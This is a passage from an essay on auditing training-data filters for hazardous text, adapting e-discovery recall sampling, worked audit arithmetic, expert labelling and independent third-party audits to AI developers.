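| Coded responsive | Removed |
| Excluded by TAR | Flagged by the blocklist but approved by the classifier |
| Excluded by keywords | Never flagged, so the classifier never scored it |
| Read and rejected by a person | None |

A developer that tested only the classifier would leave out the documents never flagged for it, which are by far the largest group. In O'Brien and colleagues' filter, about 375 million pretraining documents never reached the classifier.

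The protocol's sample sizes are much too small for a group of 375 million documents. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a sample of 1,600 contains no responsive documents, up to 0.23% of the group could still be responsive. For a group of this size, that is about 860,000 documents.

Text can also enter the training data after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of the documents they removed, and developers often add new material for the later stages of training. The developer should therefore draw its samples from the final training set.

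Blind coding carries over well. An expert can label a shuffled mix of removed and retained documents without knowing which ones the filter removed. The expert's judgment also has to be independent of the filter. O'Brien and colleagues used the same language model to extract their blocklist terms and to label their web documents, so a hazardous subject that the model missed could be missing from both the filter and the test. A human expert may also miss some subjects, but they are less likely to be the same ones.

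### An invented audit

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents and its filter removes 8.42 million, the same share as the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues. An expert codes a random 500 of the removed documents and finds 50 hazardous. At that 10% rate, the filter has removed an estimated 842,000 hazardous documents.

The expert also codes a random 2,000 of the 91.58 million retained documents and finds none hazardous. The simple estimate of recall is 100%. But by the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the retained documents could still be hazardous, which is about 137,000. The developer has therefore shown only that

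recall ≥ 842,000 ÷ (842,000 + 137,000) = 86%

Demonstrating 99% recall would require showing that the filter missed no more than about 8,500 hazardous documents, or one in roughly 10,800 of the documents retained. That would take a sample of about 32,300 retained documents with no hazardous ones among them.

The result depends heavily on how common hazardous text is. Suppose it is ten times rarer, and the filter still removes 8.42 million documents:

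| | Original example | Ten times rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous documents among 500 removed | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated hazardous documents removed | 842,000 | 84,200 |
| Most that could remain after a clean sample of 2,000 | 137,000 | 137,000 |
| Recall shown | 86% | 38% |
| Clean sample needed to show 99% | 32,300 | 323,000 |

These figures ignore the uncertainty in the sample of removed documents. With 50 hazardous documents in 500, the true share could be from about 7.5% to 13%, so the filter may have removed as few as 632,000 hazardous documents. At 95% confidence, allowing for both samples, the developer has shown only about 79% recall and needs a clean sample of about 53,000 to show 99%. Coding more of the removed documents would reduce this problem with little extra work, since one in ten of them is hazardous. In the rarer case, five hits in 500 could mean that the filter removed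 from about 27,000 to 195,000 hazardous documents, so the developer would have to enlarge both samples.

Even a very good filter could fail a test that allows no misses. If true recall is 99.5%, a sample of 32,300 has about a 22% chance of containing no hazardous documents. At 99.9% recall, the chance is about 74%. As in an elusion test, using a larger sample and allowing a few misses would make such a filter more likely to pass.

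The labels would have to be extremely accurate. If the expert wrongly marked one harmless document in 10,000 as hazardous, the sample of 32,300 would contain about three false hits and the filter would fail. A second expert could check every document the first one marked. This expert should also check the hits among the removed documents, and should not know which group each document came from. Otherwise the corrections could only raise the filter's score.

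At the pace of the contract lawyers in the Redgrave study, coding 32,300 documents would take between 800 and 1,100 hours. If experts charged $200 an hour, the audit would cost roughly $160,000 to $215,000. O'Brien and colleagues paid $476,000 for the computing for all their pretraining runs, so an audit like this would be a heavy expense for an academic project but a minor one for a company training a leading model.

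### Looking for misses when the sample is clean

Lawyers read the documents that a review missed to see whether they contain anything new. The invented audit has no misses to read, so although the developer knows that hazardous text is rare in the data it kept, it doesn't know what kind gets through.

Grossman and Cormack suggest running extra keyword searches on the excluded documents for kinds of evidence the review might have missed. They compare this to the way accountants choose items for an audit, and say it works well when wanted documents are rare and people can guess what the missing ones look like.

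A developer could start by searching near misses. O'Brien and colleagues' filter flags a document only if it contains at least two blocklist terms, so documents with exactly one are an obvious place to look. The developer could also search documents in languages absent from the classifier's training data, old papers that use outdated names, and forum posts that describe a technique in everyday words. If the searches turn up a whole category of missed text, the developer should fix the filter even if it has passed the recall test.

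These searches can't produce a recall figure, however, because they look only where someone expects to find hazardous documents. Suppose five million of the retained documents contain exactly one blocklist term. If a sample of 2,000 from that group included no hazardous documents, it would show that the group contains no more than about 7,500, but it would provide no information about the other 86.6 million retained documents.

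### Why 70% to 80% doesn't carry over

The 70% to 80% recall range suits a dispute in which both parties bear some of the burden. A requesting party that wants higher recall may have to read more irrelevant documents, or even pay for the search, as Lawson did, so it can decide that a few more emails aren't worth the trouble.

A developer saves money and keeps more useful text by accepting lower recall, but if someone uses the model to make a weapon, the victims will probably be people who never dealt with the developer and could not negotiate the recall target. At 70% recall, the filter in the example would leave about 361,000 hazardous documents in the training data, and the legal custom does not show that this would be safe.

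The range also reflects how often competent reviewers disagree about relevance, which has no bearing on how much weapons text a model can safely be trained on. Grossman and Cormack call a 70% standard "meaningless in isolation".

In litigation, an opponent can also challenge the result and a judge can order more searching. A developer usually decides by itself what counts as hazardous, who labels the sample and whether to publish the result.

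### The case for 99%

Cochrane's 99% target for its trial classifier is a closer precedent for hazard filtering. Thousands of review teams depend on that classifier, and a mistake can affect patients who have never heard of it. Similarly, everyone who uses an AI model depends on one decision by its developer about how to filter the training data. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Casper and colleagues point out that these models can spread quickly and irreversibly, so a developer that finds a gap in its filter cannot take back the copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still add other safeguards.

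The objection is that low precision has different consequences for the two filters. People discarded the irrelevant records that Cochrane's classifier kept, so its low precision only took up their time. In the invented audit, precision is 10%, so the filter has discarded about 7.6 million harmless documents, and nobody reviews them to restore any.

It is unclear how much discarding harmless text hurts a model. When O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents, the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, and its average across four general tests barely changed. Their models were small, though, and they had plenty of other text to train on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough computing power, using no filter can be the best choice. It concerns filters that remove low-quality text, but it suggests that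 discarding harmless text may hurt the largest developers more than small experiments indicate. *AI Integrity* (2026) says that many filters for deliberately corrupted data detect it well in controlled tests but discard too much harmless text at full scale.

The loss also falls mostly on neighboring subjects. A filter for weapons-related virology will tend to remove papers on vaccines. Removing an oil-price story by mistake matters less because it has thousands of substitutes. In cybersecurity, the knowledge needed to attack a system is often also needed to defend it. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only biology articles from Wikipedia with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Few developers would want to use the stricter filter.

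Removing passages instead of whole documents could allow high recall with less damage to the knowledge a model should keep. Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches in their medical experiments. When both did the same damage to a model's medical knowledge, removing individual tokens did less damage to its knowledge of biology. Their biggest models also learned much less medicine with token filtering than with document filtering. With token filtering, a model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. An audit of this kind of filter would have to count passages, so the expert would need to mark where the hazardous text begins and ends.

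It may also be impossible to measure whether a filter reaches 99% recall. It is fairly clear whether a study is a randomized trial, and Cochrane had more than 44,000 known trials for its final test. But whether a paragraph on growing viruses is hazardous depends on what else the reader knows. If the expert who codes the sample counts more documents as hazardous than the developer does, even a filter that is perfect by the developer's definition will appear to miss some, as a perfect legal search would. A developer could also reach a measured recall of 99% just by removing everything that anyone might object to.

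Grossman and Cormack propose a check that could help hazard filtering, although they say nobody had used it. Two equally qualified teams label the same sample separately. One team's labels serve as the reference standard, and the other team's recall against them shows how well a competent person would do. If the second team reached 90% recall, a filter with 90% recall would match the experts.

It would be better to apply the 99% target only to documents that two experts independently judge clearly hazardous, and to report borderline documents separately. That would keep the high standard for the text that matters most without requiring the filter to remove every paper on virology. The number has no special authority, since it partly reflects how well Cochrane's older search filter worked.

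### Facts that appear in many documents

In a lawsuit, repetition makes missing a document less serious, because the requesting party needs only one copy of a fact. For a filter the effect is reversed. If a fact appears in k documents and the filter misses documents at random, the chance that at least one copy stays in the training data is

1 − r^k

where r is the filter's recall. At 99% recall, a fact in one document has a 1% chance of getting through. A fact in ten documents has about a 10% chance, and a fact in 100 has a 63% chance.

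One copy may not be enough for a model to learn the fact, and nobody knows how many copies it takes. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents, although its developers meant to train it only on English. This suggests that small amounts of text can matter, and that counting hazardous documents can miss hazardous sentences inside otherwise harmless documents. *DETER* (2026) suggests that removing such passages may become more important as models grow, but its experiments used medical text and models of up to about a billion parameters.

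Recall also gives equal weight to all hazardous documents. Two filters could each miss 8,000 pages, but the first might miss only pages that repeat what any encyclopedia says about anthrax, while the second misses the only clear account of a difficult laboratory step. The second filter has done much more harm, because anyone could have looked up the encyclopedia facts anyway.

Even perfect recall might not be enough. Casper and colleagues ask whether a model could develop dangerous abilities from harmless text that a filter correctly approved, so a developer still has to test the trained model for hazardous knowledge. The sampling audit comes before that test and can show why the model did badly on it. If the filter had 99% recall and the model still answers hazardous questions, the developer should reconsider its definition of hazardous text. If recall was only 80%, the developer should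 improve the filter first.

### Who can label the text

Law firms can hire contract lawyers by the dozen, and Cochrane relies partly on online volunteers. Far fewer people can judge whether a document would help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer may not want to show even those people a collection of the most dangerous examples. O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly harmless stand-in, yet the dataset and test questions they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make. They expect it would be substantially harder to find the expertise to build a truly hazardous collection.

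The developer could save the specialists' time by having biologists without special clearance read all 32,300 retained documents first and send the specialists anything close to the subject. Most web pages are about things like sport or shopping and need no expert. If the biologists sent on 2%, the specialists would have about 650 documents to judge. The biologists would need to work in pairs or send on anything doubtful, because the specialists would never see a hazardous document that the biologists rejected.

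A language model could do the first reading much more cheaply, but the audit would then depend on the model detecting text that the filter missed. The model and the filter may miss the same documents, particularly if one was used in training the other. The developer could have people read a random sample of what the model rejected, though the sample would again have to be large to rule out rare mistakes.

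Another option is to audit the filter only on harmless stand-ins, such as papers on related but safe organisms. Far more people could then label the documents, but the developer would have to assume that the filter works as well on the dangerous text.

### Outside auditors

Someone outside the company has to be able to check the result, because there is no opposing party to do it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety claims. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At the second, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves and can detect whether a company has reported only its most favorable results. The paper estimates that the lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000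 and the second $1 million or more. A sampling audit of a filter would belong at the second level, because the auditor has to choose the documents.

Two of their recommendations have close counterparts in litigation. The first is that auditors should define their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company picked. Similarly, the judge in *Insulin Pricing* let a company run its search but ordered a fuller test than it had proposed. The second is that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, meaning they should assume the missing evidence would have been unfavorable.

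The proposal covers audits in general, so someone would still have to design the test for filters. It lists summaries of the training data among the things companies might show auditors, but an auditor can't draw a random sample from a summary. It also describes fuller access that includes the data itself, with auditors working on the company's premises or on monitored devices. For the highest level of assurance, auditors may need security clearances and government involvement. An audit of weapons text might need clearances even at a lower level of assurance.

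A United Nations brief (2025) lists the origin of training data among the things that outsiders can verify now or could soon, with human-led audits as one method. Such audits would show where the text came from, but not what a filter missed. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) suggests that governments could require developers to let qualified auditors run queries that trace a model's responses to particular pieces of training data. If a filtered model correctly answered a hazardous question, an auditor could use such a query to look for the document responsible. This might find misses that a random sample would almost never include, but only after the developer had trained the model.

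OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a working demonstration in which an outside evaluator searched a private document collection without seeing the documents. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analyzing private data, worked with EleutherAI, which held the collection of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator wanted to know whether it contained text about three fairly harmless biological agents: a soil bacterium, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The evaluator wrote a search program and tried it on mock data with the same structure. EleutherAI then reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents and checked the results before releasing a summary.

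| Search term | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% |

OpenMined could calculate recall because it already knew which documents were about the agents, which an auditor of a real training set would not know. The searches missed between 21% and 43% of the known documents, so an auditor who ran only keyword searches could easily conclude that a bad filter worked well.

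The same arrangement could support a random sample. The auditor's program would pick the documents, and cleared experts would label them on the developer's premises without seeing the filter's decisions. OpenMined acknowledges that the evaluator in a remote audit needs proof that the developer ran the program as agreed and on the promised data. Otherwise a developer could let the auditor sample a cleaner collection than the one it trains on. To prevent this, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the final training set before the auditor draws the sample, so that any later change would show. The auditor would also have to confirm that the developer used that set for training.

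The developer could publish the result without revealing any hazardous text. To redo the calculation, as a requesting party can under the *Broiler Chicken* order, outsiders would need the definition the experts used, the size of each group and sample, the number of hazardous documents in each sample, and the interval for recall. The auditor and the developer would keep the missed documents private, because a published list would show anyone who wanted the information where to look.
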